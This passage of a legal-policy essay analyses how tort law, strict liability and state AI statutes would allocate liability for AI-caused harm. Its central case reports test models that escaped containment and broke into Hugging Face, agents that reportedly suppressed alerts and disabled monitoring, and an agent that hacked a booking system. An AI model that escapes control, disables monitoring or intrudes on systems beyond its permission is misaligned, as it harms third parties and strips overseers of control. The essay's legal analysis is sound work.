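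No court has decided how the Act applies to an AI agent acting on its own. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but it cannot remove the statute's intent requirement.

### State AI laws and chemical plant rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closest to process safety regulation for frontier AI. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

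| | Chemical plant under OSHA's standard | Large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Study each covered process and update the study every five years | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize assessments when releasing a model |
| Changes | Review the effect on safety before making a change | Publish a new report when releasing a new or substantially modified model |
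| Incidents | Investigate accidents and near misses, starting within 48 hours | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Audits | Check compliance every three years | No compulsory outside audit |
| Maximum penalty | $165,514 per willful violation in 2025 | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires much more public disclosure than OSHA's standard, but lets the company decide more of the substance. A developer writes its own framework and the state can penalize it for not following that framework, so an unambitious framework is easier to comply with. For any company covered by the strictest duties, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

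The law covers models that developers use only internally, which ordinary product liability would miss. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, although it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that harms only another company's computers might not count, whereas the operator of a chemical plant must investigate even near misses.

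New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

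### Washington's choice between rules and lawsuits

In October 2026, the Trump administration reportedly preferred to rely on the threat of lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, also prefers existing law.

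The White House has still made demands of AI companies. On October 9, its Super Intelligence Force told them to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The demand for reports resembles the reporting duties in SB 53, but a regulation would also define an incident, set a deadline and specify a penalty.

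Existing law does not reliably hold developers responsible, because it has gaps for financial losses, internal models and break-ins that nobody intended. The administration's reliance on lawsuits therefore makes sense only if courts or Congress fill those gaps.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed that Congress make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This is close to a negligence standard, so careful developers would not be liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators has also pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Criminal liability could matter most to executives, since they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves, whatever money or insurance their company has.

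### Whether compliance should protect a firm from lawsuits

American courts usually treat a firm's compliance with safety rules as only evidence of care, so a jury may still find the firm negligent if it decides that a reasonable firm would have done more. Breaking a safety rule, however, can be enough to prove negligence.

Kerr-McGee, whose chemical plant stood near PEPCON's, also ran a plutonium plant in Oklahoma. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, was contaminated with plutonium in 1974. Federal regulators found only one violation related to her contamination, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. A jury nevertheless awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under state law.

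The argument for protecting compliant firms from liability is that a jury sees only the accident, while a regulator can consider the whole activity. A developer that must satisfy both may hold back useful services. Protection can also persuade firms to accept oversight, which is partly why Dean Ball proposes shielding developers that meet privately set standards.

The argument against protecting compliant firms from lawsuits is that they often know about dangers the rules do not cover. Suppose regulators require the paint factory's cooling system and the factory installs it, but its engineers then discover that a $10,000 valve repair would prevent another $25,000 a year in expected damage to the neighbors. The factory has good reason to make the repair if the neighbors can sue, but if compliance protects it from lawsuits, it saves $10,000 by ignoring the valve.

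AI law could reasonably give firms more protection from lawsuits when a regulator has examined the product closely and the firm has little freedom to make it safer. Two Supreme Court decisions on medical products suggest this approach, though they were decided under different statutes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred state claims that challenged the safety of a heart catheter, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved that specific device after a rigorous review. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each review of this type. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug label the agency had approved, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning on its own.

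Under SB 53, no official approves a frontier model before release. If a developer were protected from lawsuits whenever it followed its own framework, it would in effect be choosing how much care it owed to strangers. Protection like Medtronic's would be easier to justify if a regulator could refuse to approve a model and examined each one as thoroughly as the Food and Drug Administration examined the catheter.

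## Is running an AI system like storing explosives?

Many American courts make a firm that stores explosives pay for the harm from any explosion, even if it guarded the explosives carefully. If developing advanced AI is similar enough to storing explosives, a careful developer would also have to pay when its model causes harm. If not, victims would have to prove carelessness or a defect, or wait for a legislature to act.

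The Supreme Court of Alaska's decision in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978) concerned about 80,000 pounds of explosives that blew up in a storage magazine in the suburbs north of Anchorage on December 7, 1973. The nearest building that did not hold explosives was 3,820 feet away, but the blast damaged buildings two miles away and some even farther. Du Pont leased the magazine and Yukon Equipment ran it, on land the federal government had set aside for storing explosives. The companies had apparently followed the federal rules on where to put the magazine, but the court held both strictly liable. It saw no need to weigh the six factors in the second Restatement, because more than a century of decisions had settled the question for explosives.

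Some states disagree even about when strict liability applies to explosives. New Mexico's jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, applies it to using explosives but leaves their manufacture, storage and transport to negligence and nuisance law.

### The July 2026 incidents

On July 9, 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, according to Cohen and colleagues. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible. Anthropic then reported that its own models had gained similar access to three organizations.

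The known harm was modest. *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) notes that nobody encrypted Hugging Face's systems or demanded a ransom. Modal Labs, another technology company, also reported access by OpenAI's agent, according to Fortune (2026).

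OpenAI's critics say it should have known sooner. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If so, the first escape came before July 9. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days after the attack, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

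Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that he later said the company would not take legal action "at this time."

Others have acted instead:

- **August 4:** Fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that its agent had left itself about escaping its controls, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported.
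- **September 29:** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued under California's unfair competition and computer access laws. It wants an injunction against further intrusions, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.
- **November 16:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued for public nuisance and unfair competition. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

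Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls that suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST's suit and California's both accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing, and the title page of California's complaint cites only nuisance and unfair competition law. Neither suit is therefore likely to settle whether a careful developer must pay.

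### Comparing the hazards

**Known and unknown dangers.** People who store dynamite know what an explosion would do, even if they cannot predict when one will happen. AI developers are often unsure what their models might do. According to eNCA, OpenAI's developers had not anticipated the escape, but Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that such an incident was coming. Industrial hazards can also surprise their operators. PEPCON, for example, maintained that ammonium perchlorate could not detonate.

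Poor understanding of AI systems makes it more likely that reasonable care will fail, which favors strict liability. It also lets a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That argument is weak for the July breach. The UK Human Rights Blog explains that in English law, a defendant can be liable only if it could have foreseen the type of harm, but it need not have foreseen how the harm would come about. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so it could foresee hacking. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that for later incidents, proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen."

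Distance limits the damage from an explosion. The Alaska court thought strict liability would still encourage companies to store explosives in safe places, because an accident there would cost them less. An AI agent with an internet connection can cause harm at any distance, so a developer has to rely on isolating its computers. An explosion also uses up the explosives, whereas a developer that publishes a model's files cannot recall the copies. It can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it has to notice the problem first. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

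**Materials and agents.** Unlike explosives, AI agents can choose their actions, but strict liability has never been confined to passive things. Blackburn compared the reservoir in *Rylands* to straying cattle, and Weil compares frontier AI to a pet tiger. The owner of an escaped tiger cannot avoid liability by arguing that the tiger chose where to go. An agent's ability to choose may even strengthen the case for strict liability, because the agent can defeat precautions that would work on a passive material. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

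Whether AI is common depends on how a court describes the activity. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), Washington State's highest court held that hauling gasoline on public highways was abnormally dangerous, although ordinary drivers carry gasoline every day. The second Restatement's commentary treats handling high explosives as uncommon because comparatively few people do it, even though many construction projects depend on it. Similarly, many people use chatbots, but few companies train frontier models or test their hacking ability with safeguards reduced.

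The explosion near Anchorage caused physical damage to buildings, while the intruders at Hugging Face gained access to information and left the company to investigate and secure its systems. This difference matters most under existing law and would probably defeat a strict liability claim by Hugging Face in both England and the United States.

### A claim under *Rylands*

Suppose, as the UK Human Rights Blog does, that both companies were English. Hugging Face would have to establish five points:

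- **OpenAI kept something dangerous for its own purposes.** It probably did. Agents that can break into other companies' computers are likely to do mischief if they escape.
- **It was making an extraordinary use of its land.** This is arguable. Running servers is ordinary, but having agents practice hacking with reduced safeguards is not.
- **The danger escaped from OpenAI's land to Hugging Face's.** This is doubtful. The water in *Rylands* physically left the mill's land, but an agent can operate another company's computers while its own program stays where it started. A court would also have to decide whose land counts if either company rented its servers.
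- **The type of harm was foreseeable.** It was, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability.
- **The escape damaged Hugging Face's interest in land.** It did not. Reading a company's datasets does no damage to its land or buildings.

The claim would therefore fail on the last point, even if a court accepted all the others. Hugging Face might do better with trespass to goods, which protects movable property. In a 2026 case, an English court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware, but the blog found no current case about an unintentional intrusion into a database.

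### A claim under the Restatements

The Alaska court said it would have held the companies strictly liable under the second Restatement's six factors too. The July breach makes a weaker case:

| Factor | Explosives near Anchorage | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or personal property | Yes | High risk to computer systems, less clear for people and physical property |
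| Serious harm likely | Yes | Possible, but the known harm was limited |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Yes | The main dispute |
| Not in common usage | Yes | Yes, if the activity is testing frontier models for hacking ability |
| Unsuitable location | Arguable, since the area had become more populated | Arguable, if the test environment was not secure |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Debatable | Debatable, since testing can reveal dangers before release |

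Evidence that OpenAI was careless may hurt a strict liability claim, because it suggests that reasonable care could have prevented the breach. *The five-day gap* reports that Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the breach a containment failure with the safeties turned off. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If better containment would have stopped the agents, a court following *American Cyanamid* would judge the case under negligence instead. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's three intrusions, which the company blamed on a mistake in how it configured its tests.

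OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI defend against a negligence claim by arguing that it was no more careless than its rivals. But if every major lab has the problem, perhaps reasonable care cannot yet solve it, which a plaintiff must show for strict liability. A plaintiff could plead both negligence and strict liability, as the property owners did in Alaska.

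The value of the activity could also count against a plaintiff. Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The Alaska court read this factor more narrowly, as mainly protecting industries a community depends on, such as a town's cement plant. Even if San Francisco prospers from AI, that is a poor reason to deny compensation to a company elsewhere.

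The third Restatement's shorter test is harder for Hugging Face to meet. Hugging Face could probably show that testing a frontier model's hacking ability is uncommon, but section 20 also requires a highly significant risk of physical harm and covers only physical harm. The claim would fail for that reason, whether or not OpenAI had been careful.

The second Restatement also limits strict liability to "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous." The Court of Appeals of Washington (1984) quoted this limit in a case where the plaintiff cited decisions on explosives. Suppose a court decided that OpenAI's tests were abnormally dangerous because an escaped agent could shut down a power station. Hugging Face would still lose, because access to its data is a different kind of harm. But if an escaped agent did so and a patient on a ventilator died, the family's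 claim could meet the physical harm requirement and fall within this limit. The family would still have to show that reasonable care could not have removed the risk.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. He doubts that courts would adopt even this, partly because dangerous capabilities are likely to spread. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. As more developers build such models, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon, which is a condition for strict liability under the third Restatement.

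This objection is stronger for deployers than for developers. Even fifty companies training frontier models would be a comparatively small group, like the firms that handle explosives. But if anyone could download a model capable of serious hacking, running one might become as ordinary as driving. Victims would then lose the protection of strict liability just as the danger spread.

Courts also distinguish between people who use dangerous things and people who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. The third Restatement's commentary applies the same reasoning to guns, treating their misuse rather than their sale as the dangerous activity. A developer that releases a model can therefore compare itself to a gun seller. OpenAI could not make this argument about the July breach,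 because it was running its own models.

Ramakrishnan's third objection is that dangerous capabilities are hard to define. If the ability to carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure is abnormally dangerous, he asks, what about the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code? These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, and he thinks negligence law can weigh that risk directly.

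Ramakrishnan adds that releasing a dangerous capability can be justified. Once criminals have powerful hacking models, publishing a similar one might prevent more attacks than it enables, by helping companies find and fix flaws. Strict liability would then discourage a release that made the public safer. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

### Narrower rules

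A legislature could address the problem of definition by listing the capabilities that trigger strict liability. Lawmakers and regulators often draw such lines. OSHA's process safety standard, for example, applies at 7,500 pounds of ammonium perchlorate, although 7,400 pounds is nearly as dangerous. The ability to design new pathogens is a good candidate for the list because it threatens physical harm and has few ordinary uses. Hacking ability is a weaker candidate because defenders need it too. Measuring what a model can do is also harder than weighing a chemical, and a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release.

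A different rule could make a developer liable, whatever care it had taken, if a model it was testing internally got into someone else's computers. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule. The rule would apply to few companies, none of which would be acting as a seller, and a court would only have to establish that the intrusion happened, without classifying the model's abilities. It would probably need a statute, since the harm from an intrusion is often not physical. Ramakrishnan recognizes that models can cause serious harm before release, but would address it through negligence.

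The main argument against the testing rule is that it could discourage useful tests. Suppose a test costs $1 million to run, causes an average of $2 million in harm to other companies, and lets the developer fix a flaw that would otherwise cause an average of $20 million in harm after release. The test is clearly worth running. But if victims of the released model must prove negligence, and the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of their losses, fixing the flaw saves it just $2 million. The test would cost the developer $3 million, including damages, so it does better by skipping the test.

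The rule would work better if regulators required the tests, or if the developer also had to pay for harm after release. A jury might also find that skipping the tests was negligent, which would give the developer more reason to run them. Strict liability for testing alone is therefore a good way to compensate a company like Hugging Face, but it risks discouraging developers from running safety tests.

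### When a stranger causes the harm

Four young men broke into the explosives magazine near Anchorage, set a charge and fled, apparently to hide their own recent theft. Du Pont and Yukon Equipment argued that this deliberate act relieved them of liability for the explosion.

The Alaska court disagreed. A stranger's act relieves a defendant of liability only if, in hindsight, it seems highly extraordinary that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that intruders had entered their magazines at least six times before, and the court did not think it highly extraordinary for thieves to destroy a building to cover up a theft. An explosion was also exactly the harm that made storing explosives dangerous, so the companies' liability did not depend on whether they could foresee how it would start. English law is more favorable to defendants, since a stranger's act can be a defense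 under *Rylands*.

An AI agent that escapes on its own is the hazard the developer was keeping, so it is not a stranger in this sense. California law also bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its system acted autonomously.

The closest AI equivalent to the Alaska case is the theft of a model. Suppose criminals steal a developer's private model and use it to attack a hospital. If a court had already decided that keeping such a model was abnormally dangerous, *Yukon Equipment* suggests that the theft would be no defense unless it was highly extraordinary. Without such a decision, the hospital would have to show that the developer had guarded the model carelessly.

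A paying user who misuses a model differs from a thief because the developer agreed to give the user access. Besides the programming lessons that lead to a theft, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. He thinks neither developer should have to pay merely for releasing the model. Even under negligence law, courts are cautious about holding sellers liable for what their customers do. They have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers have valid driver's licenses.

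Unlike a gun shop, which has no control over a gun after selling it, a developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut off a user's access. This is a good reason to require reasonable monitoring, but a weaker reason for strict liability, since the danger still comes largely from what the user chooses to do. A developer that publishes its model gives up most of this control, so the main question in a negligence suit would be whether it should have published the model.

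Customers can also cause harm by changing a model. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. He thinks no court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer of a non-defective component liable for harm caused by other products used with it, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against such unpredictable risks. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than most components, so its developer could make the same argument.

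Developers cannot treat every deliberate misuse as unforeseeable. If a developer had already caught six users running the same scam with its model, it could hardly call a seventh case highly extraordinary. But a victim in the seventh case would still have to show that the developer had responded carelessly to the first six, unless the law treated the service as abnormally dangerous.

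## Who pays when several firms contributed or the cause is disputed?

An AI accident could raise two legal problems at once. When several firms are responsible, a court must decide how much each one owes and who bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. The court must also decide what to do if any of several firms could have caused the harm and nobody can show which one did. American courts developed their answers to these problems in cases about a motorcycle race, a hunting trip and a pregnancy drug.

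### Dividing one loss among several firms

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the loss. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole loss from any one defendant, and the defendants then work out the shares among themselves. Joint and several liability normally applies when defendants acted together, or when their separate careless acts combined to cause a single injury. If two factories' leaks each ruined a different field, each factory would pay only for the field it ruined.

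Suppose an explosion does $100 million of damage to neighbors who did nothing wrong. A jury finds the plant operator 60 percent responsible, a supplier of faulty valves 30 percent, and a customer that pressed the plant to overfill its tanks 10 percent. The operator can pay only $10 million.

| Who bears the loss | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Joint liability only at 50 percent of fault or more |
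|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Supplier | $30 million | $67.5 million | $30 million |
| Customer | $10 million | $22.5 million | $10 million |
| Victims | $50 million | none | $50 million |

Under several liability, the victims recover $50 million and bear the loss of the $50 million that the operator does not pay. Under joint and several liability, they recover everything if the supplier and the customer can pay. The table is based on the assumption that those two split the operator's unpaid $50 million three to one, in proportion to their fault, so each pays more than twice its own share.

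*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, 2018, updated June 2026) counts seven states with full joint and several liability and 14 with several liability only. The other 29 mix the two, often by making a firm jointly liable only if its share of the fault reaches a set minimum. In the example, only the operator reaches the 50 percent minimum, and it is the one firm that can't pay, so the mixed rule does not help the victims.

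### The argument over deep pockets

Glen Gregos, a teenager, crushed his spine in a cross-country motorcycle race for novices. He sued the race's sponsors, including the American Motorcycle Association, which wanted to blame his parents for letting him enter. California had recently adopted comparative fault, under which a careless victim recovers less instead of nothing. The association argued that if juries could now divide fault into percentages, each defendant should pay only its own percentage of the damages.

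In *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978), the California Supreme Court refused to adopt several liability, under which each defendant pays only its percentage of fault. The court reasoned that each careless defendant had helped cause the entire injury, whatever its share of the blame. Several liability could also leave a blameless victim bearing a bankrupt defendant's share. The court did let the association bring a claim against the injured teenager's parents for their share, so that the defendants would divide the cost by fault after the victim had collected damages.

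Justice Clark of the California Supreme Court dissented. He wrote that under the majority's rule, a defendant 10 percent at fault might have to pay 70 percent of the loss if the victim was 30 percent at fault and a second defendant, 60 percent at fault, had no money. Zavos proposed a compromise that spreads the missing share over the remaining parties, including a careless victim. The remaining defendant would then pay 25 percent and the victim would bear 75 percent. The compromise doesn't reduce the defendant's payment when the victim was blameless, as a homeowner near a chemical plant usually is.

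Voters later moved California partway toward Clark's view by passing Proposition 51 in 1986. Under section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code, defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and repairs, but each owes only its own share of damages for noneconomic losses such as pain. If $70 million of the loss in the example were economic, the supplier and the customer could owe all of it, but only $12 million of the remaining $30 million.

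Nevada returned to several liability for negligent defendants in 1987, a year before the PEPCON explosion. According to testimony to the Nevada Legislature, the change was meant to end the "deep pocket doctrine," under which a rich defendant pays for everyone, but broad exceptions have weakened the change. Under section 41.141 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, joint and several liability can still apply in cases based on strict liability, intentional torts, spills or emissions of hazardous substances, defendants acting together, or injuries from products. A similar explosion today could fall under more than one of these exceptions, and an injury caused by an AI system could fall under the last if Nevada's courts treat the system as a product.

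### How defendants recover from one another

A defendant that has paid more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. In the example, victims could collect $90 million from the customer alone, which would then seek $67.5 million from the supplier. This right depends on state law. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer report that Alabama generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers, so the customer could have to pay the entire $90 million there.

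Indemnity usually moves the whole cost from one party to another. A manufacturer may have to indemnify an innocent shop that sold its defective product, and companies can agree by contract to indemnify each other. If the supplier had promised to cover the customer's losses from bad valves, the customer could also recover its own $22.5 million. But the promise would be worth only as much as the supplier could pay, and it would not stop the victims from suing the customer.

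A settlement by one defendant can increase what the others owe, even under several liability. Nevada's several liability statute applies when a defendant argues that the victim was also careless. Jurors then divide fault only among the parties still in the case, and the judge subtracts what a settling defendant has paid. If the operator settled for its $10 million, the supplier and the customer could owe the remaining $90 million between them. A firm that expects a poorer defendant to settle early therefore has a strong reason to settle as well.

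### When nobody can show who caused the harm

All of these rules assume that a victim can connect each defendant to the injury. Charles Summers couldn't do that after he was shot while hunting quail with two companions in November 1945. Both companions fired toward him from 75 yards away, and one pellet hit his eye, but nobody could tell whose gun it came from.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court held both men liable for the whole injury. Both had been careless, and if Summers had to prove which one had shot him, both might escape liability. The court therefore required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury. It drew on an earlier case in which a patient injured while unconscious in surgery did not have to say which doctor or nurse had hurt him.

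The rule applies when every defendant was careless toward the victim and one of them must have caused the harm. Homeowners near the plant could have used it against PEPCON and Southwest Gas only by showing that both had been careless and that one of them had started the fire. If Southwest Gas had maintained its main properly, the rule would not have applied.

It also fails when too many companies could have caused the harm. Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. It was possible that none of the five companies in her appeal had made them.

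In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let the plaintiff sue if she brought in companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. If damages were $1 million, a company with 30 percent of the market would owe $300,000. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly as much harm as its own pills had caused.

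The court declined to follow *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal case about 13 children hurt by blasting caps in 12 separate explosions. Six manufacturers, almost the whole American industry, had relied partly on their trade association for safety work. The judge in *Hall* held that if the children showed that one of the six had probably made the caps, each manufacturer would have to disprove its involvement. DES had far more makers, and they had not shared control of safety in this way.

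Few companies develop frontier AI, just as few made blasting caps, but their models are not interchangeable, so a developer's market share is weak evidence of whether its model caused a particular accident. The market-share rule would fit better if dozens of companies hosted identical copies of one published model and a victim could not tell whose copy caused the harm. *Hall* might apply if developers handed their safety testing to a common body. Copying one another's tests would not be enough, since the *Sindell* court refused to treat drug companies as acting together just because they had relied on each other's testing.

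### The firms behind an AI system

*Summers* is likely to matter more for AI. Suppose agents from two companies get into a hospital's network on the same night and one agent deletes the hospital's records. If both companies were careless, the hospital could ask a court to make each prove that its own agent didn't do it. If one company took reasonable care, the hospital would have to show which agent was responsible, mostly from evidence it does not have.

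*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody controls the whole chain from developer to user. Tools and data may come from still other companies.

| Role | What it controls | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety testing, release | Test results, and usage logs if it hosts the model |
| Firm that modifies the model | Further training, safeguards it adds or removes | The altered model and its own tests |
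| Deployer | The agent's purpose, permissions and supervision | Records of the agent's actions and any alerts |
| User | The task and instructions | The instructions and the replies |
| Supplier of tools or data | The accuracy and security of what it supplies | Data versions and records of the agent's requests |

One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI developed, ran and instructed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was little responsibility to divide. More often the roles are split, as in a smaller incident in Australia. According to Axios, a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person could blame the user, the company that gave the agent its permissions, the developer of the model, or even the booking company for weak security.

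A firm's share of liability should depend partly on its control over the system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that if another company strips out a model's safeguards, the developer's share should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. This is sensible if the developer had no reason to expect the change, but less so if it knew that customers often made it, as Hobart knew that buyers removed the guards from its meat grinders. Gabison and Xian suggest that when a firm's AI agent recruits other agents, the firm's choice of the original agent could be negligent selection, while a bad choice by that agent would more likely count as negligent supervision by the firm.

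Jurors may not divide fault according to how much control each party had. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) found in an experiment with mock jurors that blame tends to shift from an AI system to the person using it. That person usually has less money than the deployer, which matters under several liability, where each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a victim loses $1 million and the user can pay only $50,000. If jurors put 80 percent of the fault on the deployer and 20 percent on the user, the victim recovers $850,000. If they shift another 30 percentage points from the deployer to the user, the victim recovers $550,000.

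The study proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI, citing the exceptions that Nevada and Oregon make for environmental harm. The mock jurors' behavior also suggested that real jurors would not find a careful deployer at fault just to help the victim collect. That is encouraging, though jurors might act differently if they knew a real person would go unpaid.

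### What contracts can shift

Gabison and Xian expect model providers to resist open-ended liability because they cannot foresee what customers will do with their models. Providers and customers can divide the risk by contract, but only after courts or legislatures have made clear what each would otherwise owe. The law firm Baker Botts advises companies to check their AI vendors, document how they deploy AI and allocate responsibility clearly in their contracts.

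A developer might agree to indemnify a bank for harm from flaws in its model, and the bank might agree to cover harm from the permissions it gives the agent. Such terms have little effect on people outside the contract, who can still sue either company. The terms can also put the cost on the wrong firm, since a large developer may be able to make a small deployer accept risks that only the developer can reduce. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that naming a customer as the system's owner should not make it responsible for parts it cannot control.

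Legislation can limit the same tactic. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, a company takes on the provider's legal duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or, in some cases, changes its purpose. This identifies who must follow the Act's rules, but a court would still have to divide the damages.

### What California's AB 316 leaves open

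The trade group TechNet warned that AB 316, California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, could amount to strict liability and prevent companies from arguing that the harm was unforeseeable or that another party made mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill did not change the basis for liability. Legislators still addressed the concern before the final version, dated September 2 in the California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

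Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent cancels an urgent operation and the patient's condition gets worse. Under the California Civil Code, the clinic can still argue that:

- it chose and supervised the agent with reasonable care
- the delay did not make the patient worse
- nobody could have foreseen the cancellation
- the developer, another company or the patient was at fault.

A company cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent made the decision by itself. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. These arguments are hard to separate, because a company can describe an agent's independent choice as unforeseeable. Courts will have to stop companies from using the permitted defense to get around the ban.

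The ban stops companies from blaming the machine, but they can still blame one another. How much this hurts the patient depends partly on whether the agent counts as a product. In California, according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability*, companies in a defective product's chain of distribution are jointly responsible for all of the victim's damages, including pain, although courts have disagreed about how far this rule extends. In a negligence suit, the patient could collect from each company only its own share of the damages for pain.

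### Making the deployer answer for everything

A simpler approach would make one company responsible from the start. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, proposes treating an AI system's actions as those of whoever deploys it. Anthropic would be liable for Claude's actions even when Claude runs on Google's hardware, and Google would be liable for those of the Chinese model Kimi if Google ran it. Where the law requires intent, a court would look for intent in the AI's behavior.

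The victim would not have to investigate the supply chain, and the deployer could not avoid liability by blaming the developer. The proposal resembles nuclear liability law, which channels claims to plant operators, but it lacks that law's compulsory insurance. It also covers crimes, and this part drew the sharpest objections. One commenter argued that a dog's owner should pay when the dog bites someone, but that the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another doubted that prosecutors would charge a company over a single offense by an ordinary employee, so treating AI like an employee might change less than the author hoped.

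It is also unclear who counts as the deployer when a customer uses a model through a website. The author answers that the customer and the company could both be liable, in different ways. This brings back some of the division the proposal was supposed to avoid.

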